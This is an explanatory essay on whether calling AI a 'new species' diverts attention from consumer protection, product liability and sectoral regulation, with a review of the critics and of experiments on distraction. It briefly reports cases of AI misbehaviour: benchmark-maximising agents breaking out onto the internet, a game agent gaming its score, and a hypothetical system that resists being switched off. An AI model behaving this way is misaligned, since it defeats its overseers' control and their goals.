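# Whether Describing AI as a New Species Crowds Out Ordinary Regulation

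## What the species description says, and what ordinary regulation does

The law mostly treats artificial intelligence (AI) as something that companies make and sell. Some scientists, executives and writers instead describe the most advanced systems as a new kind of living or thinking being with aims of its own, using terms such as "digital species", "alien mind" and "creature". Critics say this "species framing" draws attention, lawmaking and legal responsibility away from ordinary regulation, meaning the consumer protection, product liability and industry-specific rules that already bind companies. Defenders reply that the framing motivates oversight that those rules cannot supply.

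The alleged effect is crowding out, in which one issue takes a scarce resource (public concern, official time or legal responsibility) that another would otherwise have had. Most of the difficulty is in establishing what would have happened otherwise. If a legislature holds hearings on runaway AI and passes no law on faulty chatbots, the hearings crowded out the law only if the legislature would have passed it without them.

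### Four versions of the description

Mustafa Suleyman (2024), chief executive of Microsoft AI, gave a mild version of the species description in a TED talk. He said he was no longer satisfied with his usual answers to the question of what AI is, including that it is just another general-purpose technology, like printing or steam. That answer is close to the normal technology view, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's position that AI is a general-purpose tool, like electricity, that people can keep under control. Suleyman instead proposed thinking of AI as "something like a new digital species". He argued that tools stay entirely under human control, whereas AI systems converse, make rudimentary plans and can act on their own if people let them.

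Suleyman pictured these beings as companions and colleagues, but he hedged the idea heavily. He told the audience not to take it too literally, and *What is AI anyway?*, Microsoft AI's page for the talk, describes the idea as a metaphor. Afterwards, when the host, Chris Anderson, remarked that a digital species could copy itself in nanoseconds, Suleyman conceded that this was a weakness of the framing, because software, unlike a species, will replicate itself only if engineers design it to.

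He has since turned the phrase into a warning. In August 2025, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, he urged developers to build AI for people and "not to be a digital person". A year later Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, called AI systems "sequence completion engines, internally hollow". He kept to that view while recounting an incident in which roughly 1,200 AI agents, instructed to maximise a benchmark score, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and broke out onto the live internet. In this essay, he thinks Anthropic, a competing developer, will create a "synthetic species" if it trains its model Claude to believe that it may be conscious and may deserve rights. According to The News International's *Microsoft warns AI could become a rival ‘silicon species’* (2026), his criteria for a species are that a system sets its own goals, earns its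 own money and owns its own assets. In this later usage, a species would result from a company's choices about training rather than simply arrive.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari mainly stresses that AI makes decisions. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about his book *Nexus*, he reads the letters AI as "alien intelligence", meaning that it processes information and decides in a fundamentally different way from humans. People chose what a printing press printed and which cities an atom bomb hit, but he argues that AI begins to make such choices itself. In *AI and the Paradox of Trust*, a talk in Beijing, Harari (2025) said that a machine counts as AI only if it can learn as well as act automatically. He has also described AI as a rival to humans. Fortune (2023) reported him calling it an "alien species" that could bring about human extinction.

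Yet many of the alien agents that Harari lists in the interview decide who gets a loan, a job or a university place, and banks and employers are already subject to laws on those decisions. In *AI is not an agent*, a reply from the Oxford Internet Institute, Anoush Margaryan (2025) rejects Harari's premise and insists that AI is a tool.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell compares the power AI could have over humans with the power humans have over gorillas. Russell (2017), in *3 principles for creating safer AI*, named this the gorilla problem. The ancestors of gorillas produced the line that led to humans, and gorillas now live at human discretion. "Their species has essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow," he writes in a passage of *Human Compatible* that *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) reproduces. According to *Generative AI in Cybersecurity*, the danger requires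 a system that is at least as capable as the smartest human in every field, has a goal that almost nobody shares, and cannot be corrected or switched off. The system does not have to be alive, or even strange, for the comparison to hold.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) endorses the caution behind the comparison but identifies two weaknesses in it. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice, so intelligence alone may not explain human dominance. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, while people control many aspects of how they build AI. Suleyman concedes this second point too, and it matters a good deal for law because a manufacturer can be held liable only if the product has one.

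Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worries most about opacity. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) told a conference in Berkeley that AI is "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He said that developers grow these systems more than they make them, setting the initial conditions for something too complex for anyone to have designed. His argument does not depend on whether the systems are sentient. He fears behaviour that their makers can neither fully explain nor predict. He gave the example of a boat in a video game, which researchers at OpenAI had trained to score points. It kept circling, hitting the same high-score barrel and setting itself on fire, and never finished the race.

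The policies Clark drew from this would be familiar to a consumer agency. He urged people worried about jobs to force AI companies to share economic data, and people worried about mental health and child safety to force the companies to monitor their platforms and share what they find. In the same list, he asked for published details on misaligned systems (those whose goals diverge from what people want). One speech doesn't show how such talk affects an audience, but it does show that someone can see AI as a creature and still pay attention to present harms. The example is limited because Clark asked for disclosure, which neither compensates an injured person nor takes a bad product off sale.

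### Species, human traits and extinction

Arguments about crowding out tend to group the species framing with two other ways of talking about AI. Anthropomorphic language gives AI human traits, as in "the chatbot decided to refuse my refund". It is weaker than a species framing, and people use it daily about programs they regard as ordinary software. The existential-risk narrative is the claim that AI could cause human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Harari made that claim in 2023 while describing AI as an alien species, but Suleyman's 2024 talk described AI as a species without predicting extinction. A speaker can also make the claim while treating AI as a tool, for instance by warning that terrorists might use it to design a pathogen.

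The distinction affects what researchers can measure. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked about 12,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the sentence "AI is like…". To score each answer for human-likeness, they masked the word for AI and used a language model to estimate which pronoun would fill the gap:

A = log [ (P(he) + P(she)) / P(it) ]

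A score above zero means that a human pronoun is more likely to fit, as it is for "AI is a teacher". The metaphors' human-likeness rose by 34 per cent over the period, and their warmth by 41 per cent. These increases are good evidence of a shift towards anthropomorphic language but poor evidence about species framings. Most people would call an alien "it", so a score that depends on "he" and "she" would probably rate Harari's alien as less human than a teacher. Cheng and colleagues also linked the metaphors to people's trust in AI and willingness to use it, but not to what people want regulators to do.

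Experiments on crowding out have a similar gap. Researchers who test the distraction hypothesis, the claim that hearing about existential risk lowers concern about present harms, show people messages about catastrophe. Researchers who study blame mostly vary how humanlike or independent an AI system seems. Few if any have told one group that AI is a new species and another that it is a product, and then asked both about consumer law. The effects of the species framing therefore mostly have to be inferred from experiments that tested something else.

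### From a description to a type of law

There is a reason to think that the inference might hold, which is that officials, like everyone else, handle new things by likening them to old ones. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, collected 55 analogies for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* and set beside each one the issues that it emphasises for policymakers. The atlas runs from what AI is (a brain, a trick) to its side effects (a pollutant, a source of legal uncertainty). These entries bear most directly on the species debate:

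| Description of AI | Issues that Maas lists beside it |
|---|---|
| Product | Business as usual, procurement, product safety rules |
| Tool | Reliability and engineering |
| Agent | Incentives and goals, divided loyalties, power drifting away from humans |
| Alien | Inhumanity, incomprehensibility, deception |
| Next evolutionary stage | The long run of history, posthuman ethics |

The word "product" connects AI to a body of law that already has officials, procedures and precedents, while "alien" and "next evolutionary stage" have no such law behind them. A legislator who starts from those terms has to create a regulator as well as rules, and this is probably the most plausible way that the species description could crowd out ordinary regulation, as critics fear. But the atlas is one scholar's account of a debate, and Maas did not measure what legislators do after hearing each term.

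He does give cases in which a description had consequences. The US military described the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and outer space, and this framing supported the creation of US Cyber Command. Liability can also depend on a comparison. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields American online services from liability for what their users post. If judges compare a chatbot to a search engine, its maker may get some of that protection. If they regard the chatbot's answers as new content, the maker may be liable for them.

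Describing AI as a product can also hide risks. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* summarises Maas's concern that officials who think in terms of products may miss risks that arise during development, and harms to fundamental rights that do not look like harms to consumers. The product description could therefore crowd out attention to these problems. But the effect of a single word is probably limited. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which researchers described crime to some people as a beast and to others as a virus. Those who read about a virus put more weight on remedies in the style of public health, but a majority of them still preferred law and order, though a smaller majority than among those who read about a beast.

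### One faulty chatbot

Suppose a company sells a bedtime chatbot built on a language model it rents from a large developer. The company advertises "clinically proven relief from insomnia", though no clinic has tested the product. The chatbot tells a user to double her dose of sleeping tablets, and she ends up in hospital.

A consumer protection agency would begin with the advertisement. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices in most kinds of business. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the decision to buy, and the FTC need not prove that anyone meant to lie. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC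 can demand documents, then negotiate an order or bring a case. Here the words "clinically proven" would probably be enough for a case. An order could make the company drop the claim, with financial penalties if it later broke the order. The woman in hospital might get little from this, since the FTC acts for the public and she cannot sue under its statute herself.

She could herself sue under product liability law, which requires makers and sellers to pay for harm from defective products. Her lawyers would probably allege a design defect, a fault in the product's design and therefore in every copy. In many American states they would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that without it the product was not reasonably safe. An obvious alternative is a filter that stops the chatbot from recommending doses and refers the user to a pharmacist.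 Some courts instead ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Under either test, the lawyers must prove that the advice led to the injury.

A good claim could still fail in the United States, where judges have disagreed about whether software is a product, although the European Union's 2024 directive on product liability expressly includes it. The company may also be judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay for the harm it causes, so the threat of a lawsuit does not fully deter it.

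Sectoral rules govern one industry or use, such as medical devices, cars or lending, whether or not AI is involved. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and whether a product counts as one depends largely on what its maker says it is for. An app that promises a calmer bedtime is generally outside the device rules, but one that promises to treat insomnia is probably a medical device, and the company would normally need the FDA's permission before selling it. For a moderate-risk device, the maker usually has to show that it is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market. For the riskiest devices, the maker must supply evidence of safety and effectiveness, generally from clinical studies. After the sale, makers must report deaths and serious injuries. FDA review might have caught the bad advice before the woman read it, provided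 that the company applied for permission or somebody at the agency noticed that it had not.

Officials and judges examine what a company claimed, how it designed the chatbot and the purpose it sold it for, without having to decide whether the chatbot thinks.

Frontier oversight applies further up the supply chain, to developers of the most capable AI models. It places duties on them because of what their models can do, regardless of what the models are sold for. Lawmakers often identify these developers by the amount of computation they use in training. Typical duties are to test a model for dangerous abilities, publish a safety plan and report grave incidents to the government. In the example, these duties would fall on the developer that rents out the language model, if its model is powerful enough, and they would be the same without the bedtime app. One user's overdose would ordinarily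 be too small an event to report under rules of this kind. If the same model could also guide someone through making a pathogen, the FTC might still find the advertisement honest and the FDA might still find the insomnia treatment sound, and neither would have had a reason to test for that ability.

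## The critics' argument, step by step

The best-known critique comes from scholars of AI ethics, and much of it began as a reply to an open letter. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. FLI warned of "digital minds" that nobody could reliably control. The first work cited in the letter was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, whose authors objected to the letter at once.

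In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell complained that the letter promoted priorities that helped FLI's supporters, who included the Musk Foundation. She called ignoring present harms "a privilege that some of us don't have". Her co-author Emily Bender, a linguist, objected to how the letter described AI. According to Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, Bender agreed that the laboratories were in an out-of-control race but denied that anyone had built or was building a "digital mind". In a joint statement, Mitchell, Bender and their co-authors asked regulators to look at what companies were already doing and to make them disclose their training data.

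Bender's remark is one of the few times these critics attack something close to a species framing. Most of their later writing is about the existential-risk narrative or anthropomorphic language, so it only partly applies to describing AI as a new species.

### Who displaces what

In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* made a political argument against talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, quotes their claim that the spectre of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, note the editorial's further complaints that doomsday talk speeds up a race between nations to build AI and lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risk.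 On this account, technology companies crowd out both the case for regulation and the other people who wanted a say in it.

Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Bender were more specific about the neglected harms in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, first published in Scientific American in August 2023. They list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft through software that manages workers, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. They fear that regulators will lose sight of these harms, and they blame corporate laboratories for publishing "pseudoscientific research reports" that direct officials towards imaginary scenarios. Their main policy example is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Biden in the summer of 2023, which they call toothless. The commitments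 may well be weak policy, but they are a case of crowding out only if Biden would have obtained something firmer on, say, wage theft had the executives talked about that instead. Hanna and Bender offer no evidence that he would have.

In their article, the critics compare language models to Magic 8 Balls and deny that the models can reason, which is hard to maintain about the models of 2026. The harms they list are still a concern, because a landlord can use a program to discriminate just as easily whether or not it can reason.

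BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) describes a different mechanism, in which present harms such as invented facts, lost creative work and breaches of privacy look trivial next to human extinction. Someone with ample time to worry about both may still come to regard the present harms as less serious. Researchers can test for this by asking people how bad they think each harm is.

In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Timnit Gebru, who also co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", and the philosopher Émile Torres look to ideology to explain why artificial general intelligence (AGI) became a dominant goal in the field. AGI means systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven movements, including transhumanism, which favours enhancing human beings with technology, and longtermism, which puts great weight on the well-being of future generations.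 Gebru and Torres trace the thinking behind AGI to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and they accuse the AGI movement of using the language of "safety" to "evade accountability". They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because people can develop safety protocols for those.

Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, regards the bundle as a loose group of beliefs and questions whether the label explains anything, but the point about defined tasks doesn't depend on the label. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) also recommends several specific goals in place of one, arguing that the AGI narrative makes it harder to choose good ones. Ordinary regulation faces a similar difficulty, since the FDA can ask whether an insomnia app treats insomnia but would struggle to ask whether a system that does everything is safe. Bender (2026), in *Artificial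 Intelligence*, goes further and denies that the term refers to a coherent set of technologies. She also traces how people have used the idea to allocate resources.

Bender and Hanna turned their case into a book, *The AI Con* (2025). The publisher's summary calls fears about AI "symptoms of the hype" that companies use to justify taking data and replacing meaningful work, while unreliable products enter hospitals, schools and police forces. In *Taking on the AI Con*, an interview with Tech Policy Press, they treat educating the public and educating policymakers as in one sense the same project. This implies that public fear can lead to bad law, and in May 2026 they offered Senator Bernie Sanders as a new example. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) criticised him for hosting a panel called "The Existential Threat of AI" with Max Tegmark, a co-founder of FLI.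 However, one panel takes very little of a senator's time, and the example would be stronger if they had found something Sanders dropped to make room for it.

Other critics are more concerned with responsibility. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) object to sentences such as "the model creates realistic video" because they describe the system as an agent and so hide the people who build and use it. In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, written for the privacy organisation EPIC, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) add that such language lets large technology companies control the discussion of regulation.

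Some critics also suspect that alarm is a form of marketing. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) finds an example in a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's training, failures and safety breaches. Harari tells a frightening story about GPT-4 almost exactly as OpenAI told it in the model's card, which left out the prompts and interventions that people supplied. The card resembles the list of side effects in a drug advertisement, except that the law requires the list and OpenAI volunteered the card. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, wants the laboratories to act like "normal consumer product companies" and justify what their tools cost. After Anthropic said in June 2026 that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute dismissed such announcements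 as a way to "manufacture public trust". Motives are hard to test, because a sincere executive and a cynical one could publish the same warning. But a warning can crowd out ordinary regulation whatever its motive, since an honest one can take up just as much of a regulator's time.

Critics often propose fairly conventional remedies. In *AI Risks*, an October 2023 essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders want governments to "double down on the rules that we know limit corporate power", although they would also like a publicly run alternative to corporate AI. They warn against letting prophecies of doom distract from more immediate concerns, but they think a civilisation is big enough to tackle more than one problem at a time, so they see the distraction as avoidable.

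Some writers who side with the critics doubt that exposing hype will achieve much. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, call that approach "dangerously inadequate" at a time when officials revoke visas because an AI tool flagged someone's speech. If they are right, most of the work of regulation would remain even if the public stopped believing in digital minds.

### The argument as premises

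Swoboda and colleagues, most of whom are philosophers, rebuilt the critique as a formal argument. They drew on the *Nature* editorial, a blog post by the philosopher David Thorstad and remarks by Gebru and others, and they aimed for a plausible line of reasoning that need not match any one critic's words. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects: (a) it increases hype and investment; (b) technology executives come to dominate policy discussions, where they argue for self-regulation; (c) companies steer public debate towards future risks; and (d) politicians concentrate their proposals on future AI.
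2. If it has those effects, it distracts from dealing with the harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from dealing with those harms.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Their answers are mostly sceptical. Co-author Risto Uuk works at FLI, which published the pause letter, and the paper's evidence ends in 2024. Both facts are reasons to look closely at the paper's examples, though neither refutes its argument.

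Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues know of no evidence that fear of extinction drove the increase. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and then caused the fear, and they add that investors' money could also pay for work on present problems. ChatGPT probably does explain most of the rise. Public awe could still have made a smaller contribution, which would be enough to support the argument about marketing, but the critics have not measured it.

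On executives, Swoboda and colleagues note that academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk, and that tobacco and energy executives gained great influence over policy while playing down the risks of their products. Signatures are poor evidence of who gets to meet ministers, and the comparison with tobacco doesn't explain why AI executives have advertised the danger. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) raises the same puzzle for the critics' side, arguing that industry leaders who believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down their data centres. Still, the executives' wealth would probably have got them their meetings whatever they said about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that lobbying for self-regulation can distract from present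 harms, but they attribute the lobbying to the ordinary pursuit of profit.

Swoboda and colleagues have weaker evidence on what companies talk about. They cite Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, who in February 2024 called biased and historically inaccurate images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. Pichai was responding to a public embarrassment, so the episode is weak evidence of what Google raises with legislators when it can choose the subject. They also cite whistleblowers who accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. If the accusation is true, OpenAI wanted less discussion of any kind of danger, which counts against the critics. Swoboda and colleagues concede that companies could cause some distraction by talking only about systems that do not yet exist, but they consider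 this tactic risky because frightened politicians may regulate more.

The claim about politicians was the easiest to check, and in 2024 it looked weak. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes. He vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, arguing among other things that it overlooked smaller, specialised models. Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. These cases refute the strong claim that talk of extinction stops politicians from dealing with anything else. But they don't show whether the same politicians might have passed more laws on ordinary harms, or stricter ones, if they had never heard of existential risk.

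What legislatures did after 2024 is stronger evidence, for either side, than anything Swoboda and colleagues could use. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* describes how policymakers moved away from existential risks at the 2025 Paris AI summit, and approves of the change for now, partly because resources are limited. If attention to existential risk had been crowding out ordinary regulation, then ordinary regulation should have advanced as that attention declined.

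The second premise assumes that attention to one danger comes at the expense of another. Swoboda and colleagues reply that attention is not always zero-sum, relying heavily on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that Google searches about AI ethics had grown or held steady and that ethics organisations had kept their funding. This evidence is suggestive at best, because interest in many AI-related subjects rose after ChatGPT, and interest in ethics could have risen less than it otherwise would have. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have since tested the distraction hypothesis directly in experiments. Swoboda and colleagues also admit that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing bias from training data may be a priority for someone worried about discrimination but useless to someone worried about extinction.

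Their reconstruction makes the critics' argument easier to refute than it needs to be. It joins four effects in one premise, so refuting any one of them defeats the argument as written. A critic could abandon the claims about investment, executives and company messaging and still be right about lawmakers. The four effects also leave out legal responsibility, which matters a great deal to Bender and Inie.

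### Whether extinction deserves the attention

Price has a different complaint about the *Nature* editorial, which he first made in July 2023 with a co-author, as Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*. He thinks that the editors had no business dismissing the risk. His principle, "big bang, low bar", is that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price gives no formula, but a simple version would be:

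p* = c / L

Here L is the size of the loss, c is the expected loss that people are prepared to ignore, and p* is the probability below which they may ignore the risk. If the loss is a million times larger, the threshold is a million times lower.

Price illustrates the principle with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers who had warned that its seals might fail in cold weather. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Where eight billion lives are at stake, he suggests using the safety record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. The burden of proof then falls on those who want to set the danger aside, and he doubts that *Nature*'s editors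 could have had the expertise to meet it.

Price answers two objections. The first is that nobody has objective probabilities for an AI catastrophe. He replies that risk managers often have to work with rough expert judgement. The second is "Pascal's mugging", the worry that a tiny chance of a large enough loss could justify banning almost anything. He considers it irrelevant here because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

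This answers the editors' phrase "fearmongering narratives" well, but it does not show that nothing gets crowded out. A hospital is right to treat a heart attack before a broken wrist, but the patient with the broken wrist still waits longer. Price accepts that finite time and money force choices, but he thinks this favours dealing with both kinds of risk together, since early decisions about a technology can constrain later ones. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, also want people to talk about present harms. Whether officials and voters manage to deal with both kinds of risk is a question of fact, and the answer could be no even if Price is right about the size of the risk.

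### What would count as crowding out

A case counts as crowding out only if some resource is scarce, the new-species framing draws on it, ordinary regulation loses something measurable, and there is no better explanation for the loss.

Suppose a state legislature employs only one lawyer who can draft technology bills. She is halfway through a bill requiring chatbot companies to refund customers misled by their products. Her committee chair then hears a speech about alien minds and tells her to write a frontier oversight bill instead, and the session ends with no refund bill. This example meets three of the argument's conditions: her time was scarce, the speech redirected it, and a consumer protection bill is missing as a result. The argument also requires that the refund bill would have passed without the speech, which would be false if lobbyists had already persuaded a majority to vote against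 it.

The condition about framing is met only if the description of AI as a new species caused the lawyer to lose those weeks of work. If the chair had instead heard a warning about terrorists armed with AI, the lawyer would have lost the same weeks to an existential-risk narrative that doesn't involve a new species. If the chair had dropped the refund bill for fear that American companies would fall behind Chinese ones, neither the new-species framing nor the existential-risk framing would be to blame, even if the chair often mentioned superintelligence.

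Researchers can seldom observe a chain of events this closely. They can instead compare legislatures that often heard AI described as a new species with similar ones that rarely did, or run survey experiments. Experiments are better at showing cause and effect, but their participants rarely draft laws.

The resources also differ in how scarce they are. Official time is the clearest case, since a committee that spends an afternoon on runaway AI cannot spend it on lending, although one bill can deal with both. Public concern can grow, so someone who starts to worry about extinction can still worry about a refused mortgage. Courts can sometimes hold two companies fully liable for the same injury, so legal responsibility becomes scarce only if people who blame the machine blame its maker less. The injured person would then have trouble getting compensation, because the machine has no money.

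The critique can therefore be wrong about one resource and right about another. If an experiment found that readers worried about extinction and discrimination at once, that would count against the distraction hypothesis, but it wouldn't show how a committee divides its time or how a jury divides blame.

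## Whether talk of extinction lowers concern about present harms

Public concern is the easiest of the three resources to study because researchers can ask people what worries them. The distraction hypothesis is based on an older theory about how issues compete for the public's attention.

### How one issue could displace another

News coverage influences which issues people think are important, an effect communication scholars call agenda-setting. Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, argued that the process is zero-sum, so one issue gains only when another loses. A network newscast at the time had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories. People named no more than four or five important issues on average, even when surveys let them list as many as they liked. Zhu thought politicians were under the same constraint and often preferred to deal with one problem at a time.

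With a single rival issue, Zhu's model of this competition comes to:

ΔP = b(M × Q) − c(N × P)

P is the share of the public that names an issue as the country's most important problem, and ΔP is the change in that share by the following week. Q is the share that names a rival issue. M and N are the amounts of news about the issue and the rival, respectively. News about the issue shifts some people's concern from the rival to the issue (M × Q), and news about the rival shifts some in the other direction (N × P). b and c measure the strength of these two effects. If the issue is biased lending software and the rival is extinction, the model expresses the critics' claim that news about extinction reduces concern about the software.

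Zhu tested the model on 48 weeks of American news and polling from 1990 and 1991, and the results supported it only in part. News about the budget deficit reduced concern about the Gulf conflict, and news about the conflict reduced concern about the deficit. But both kinds of news increased concern about the recession, probably because reporters covering the deficit or the war often speculated about damage to the economy. Zhu counted four of the six relationships between issues as competitive, though only the two between the deficit and the war were statistically significant. An article about runaway AI could similarly increase concern about jobs or fraud if the reporter also mentions them.

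The evidence that issues compete for public concern looks stronger over a longer period. Peng and Zhu (2022), in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, analysed Gallup polls from 1958 to 2020 and found that issues mostly competed, with no change over time in the balance between competition and cooperation. But Gallup asked people to name the "most important problem", which creates much of the competition, because someone who has become more worried about everything still has to choose what to name.

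According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis in psychology, people have limited emotional resources for worry, so a new threat reduces worry about old ones. A rival hypothesis, affect generalisation, is that worry spreads from one threat to others. The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers compare the two, since it gave almost everyone a large new worry at once. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry*, tracked attention to climate change and worry about it in the United States, Italy and China. Attention fell during the pandemic, but worry did not. In Britain, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed 1,858 people in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little sign that their concern about climate change had diminished.

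If AI works the same way, talk of extinction could take up news coverage without making anyone less worried about present harms. Worry may even spread from one AI risk to another more easily than it did between the pandemic and climate change, because a biased lending program and a runaway system are both AI, while a virus and a warming climate have different causes.

### The headline experiments

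*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the most direct test. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024 (Study 1), 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May (Study 2), and 4,800 Americans in June (Study 3). Nobody took part twice. They drew the samples from Prolific, an online survey panel, and balanced them for ideology and gender.

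In each study, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read five about immediate risks, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi took real news items and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times, so that only the content would differ between groups.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi measured AI's "capability" by asking how likely AI was to cause a problem "or be capable of causing" it. They later suspected that this question mixed up how probable a harm was with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately about likelihood (whether it would happen within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it did). In Study 3 they asked all three questions.

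The table gives the main estimates. Each β is the change in the average rating, in scale points, that Hoes and Gilardi attribute to the existential headlines. They registered 69 hypotheses before collecting data. With that many tests, three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance alone. The adjusted P-values allow for this.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | β | Adjusted P |
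|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
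| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

People who read the headlines about existential risk thought AI more capable of causing it, as intended. If the distraction hypothesis were right, the estimates for immediate risks would be negative. Six of the seven are positive, although only one of the six is statistically significant after adjustment. That one, from Study 1, suggests that worry about existential risk spread a little to immediate risks. But the control group had read nothing, so the result might show only that reading anything about AI makes its dangers seem more real.

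The negative estimate deserves more attention than the paper's title suggests. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a result that narrowly missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance. The mechanism described in the BMJ article, in which present harms come to look trivial beside the end of humanity, would produce this result. The critics would have had decent evidence if Hoes and Gilardi had stopped there.

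They repeated the question in Study 3 and did not find the drop again. Study 3 is the better test because it had more participants and each of them rated every statement about immediate risks, whereas each participant in Study 2 rated only one, chosen at random. But half the people in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American, so Study 3 would have missed an effect confined to Britain.

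Study 3 also leaves room for a small effect. The unadjusted P-value for impact was 0.45, which corresponds to an estimate about 0.76 standard errors from zero. That is enough to work out a rough 95 per cent interval:

standard error ≈ 0.11 / 0.76 ≈ 0.15

interval ≈ 0.11 ± (1.96 × 0.15) ≈ −0.18 to +0.40

The data therefore fit anything from a fall of about a fifth of a point on a ten-point scale to a rise of about two-fifths. A large distraction effect is very unlikely, at least among Americans who have read five headlines, but a slight one is still possible. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is about as much as the data support. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes likewise said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness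 to present ones.

In every group, participants thought that immediate risks were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them. More surprisingly, they rated the impact of the two about equally. Anyone who accepts Price's argument about the size of the stakes would expect extinction to score far higher. Participants may have rated anything that sounded bad highly. If so, the impact question is a poor way to detect whether one harm makes another look small.

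### How far the experiments reach

A regulator would most like to know whether the headlines changed what people wanted the government to do. Study 2 included questions on support for AI governance and policies, and the surveys also covered a petition for responsible AI development. But the article's main results are only about capability, likelihood and impact, so its central finding concerns beliefs about risk. A person could think biased lending software is as harmful as before and still want Congress to deal with superintelligence first.

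Five headlines are also far less exposure than the years of speeches, films and front pages that critics worry about. A single reading can't show whether repetition would make people more absorbed by extinction or more used to hearing about it.

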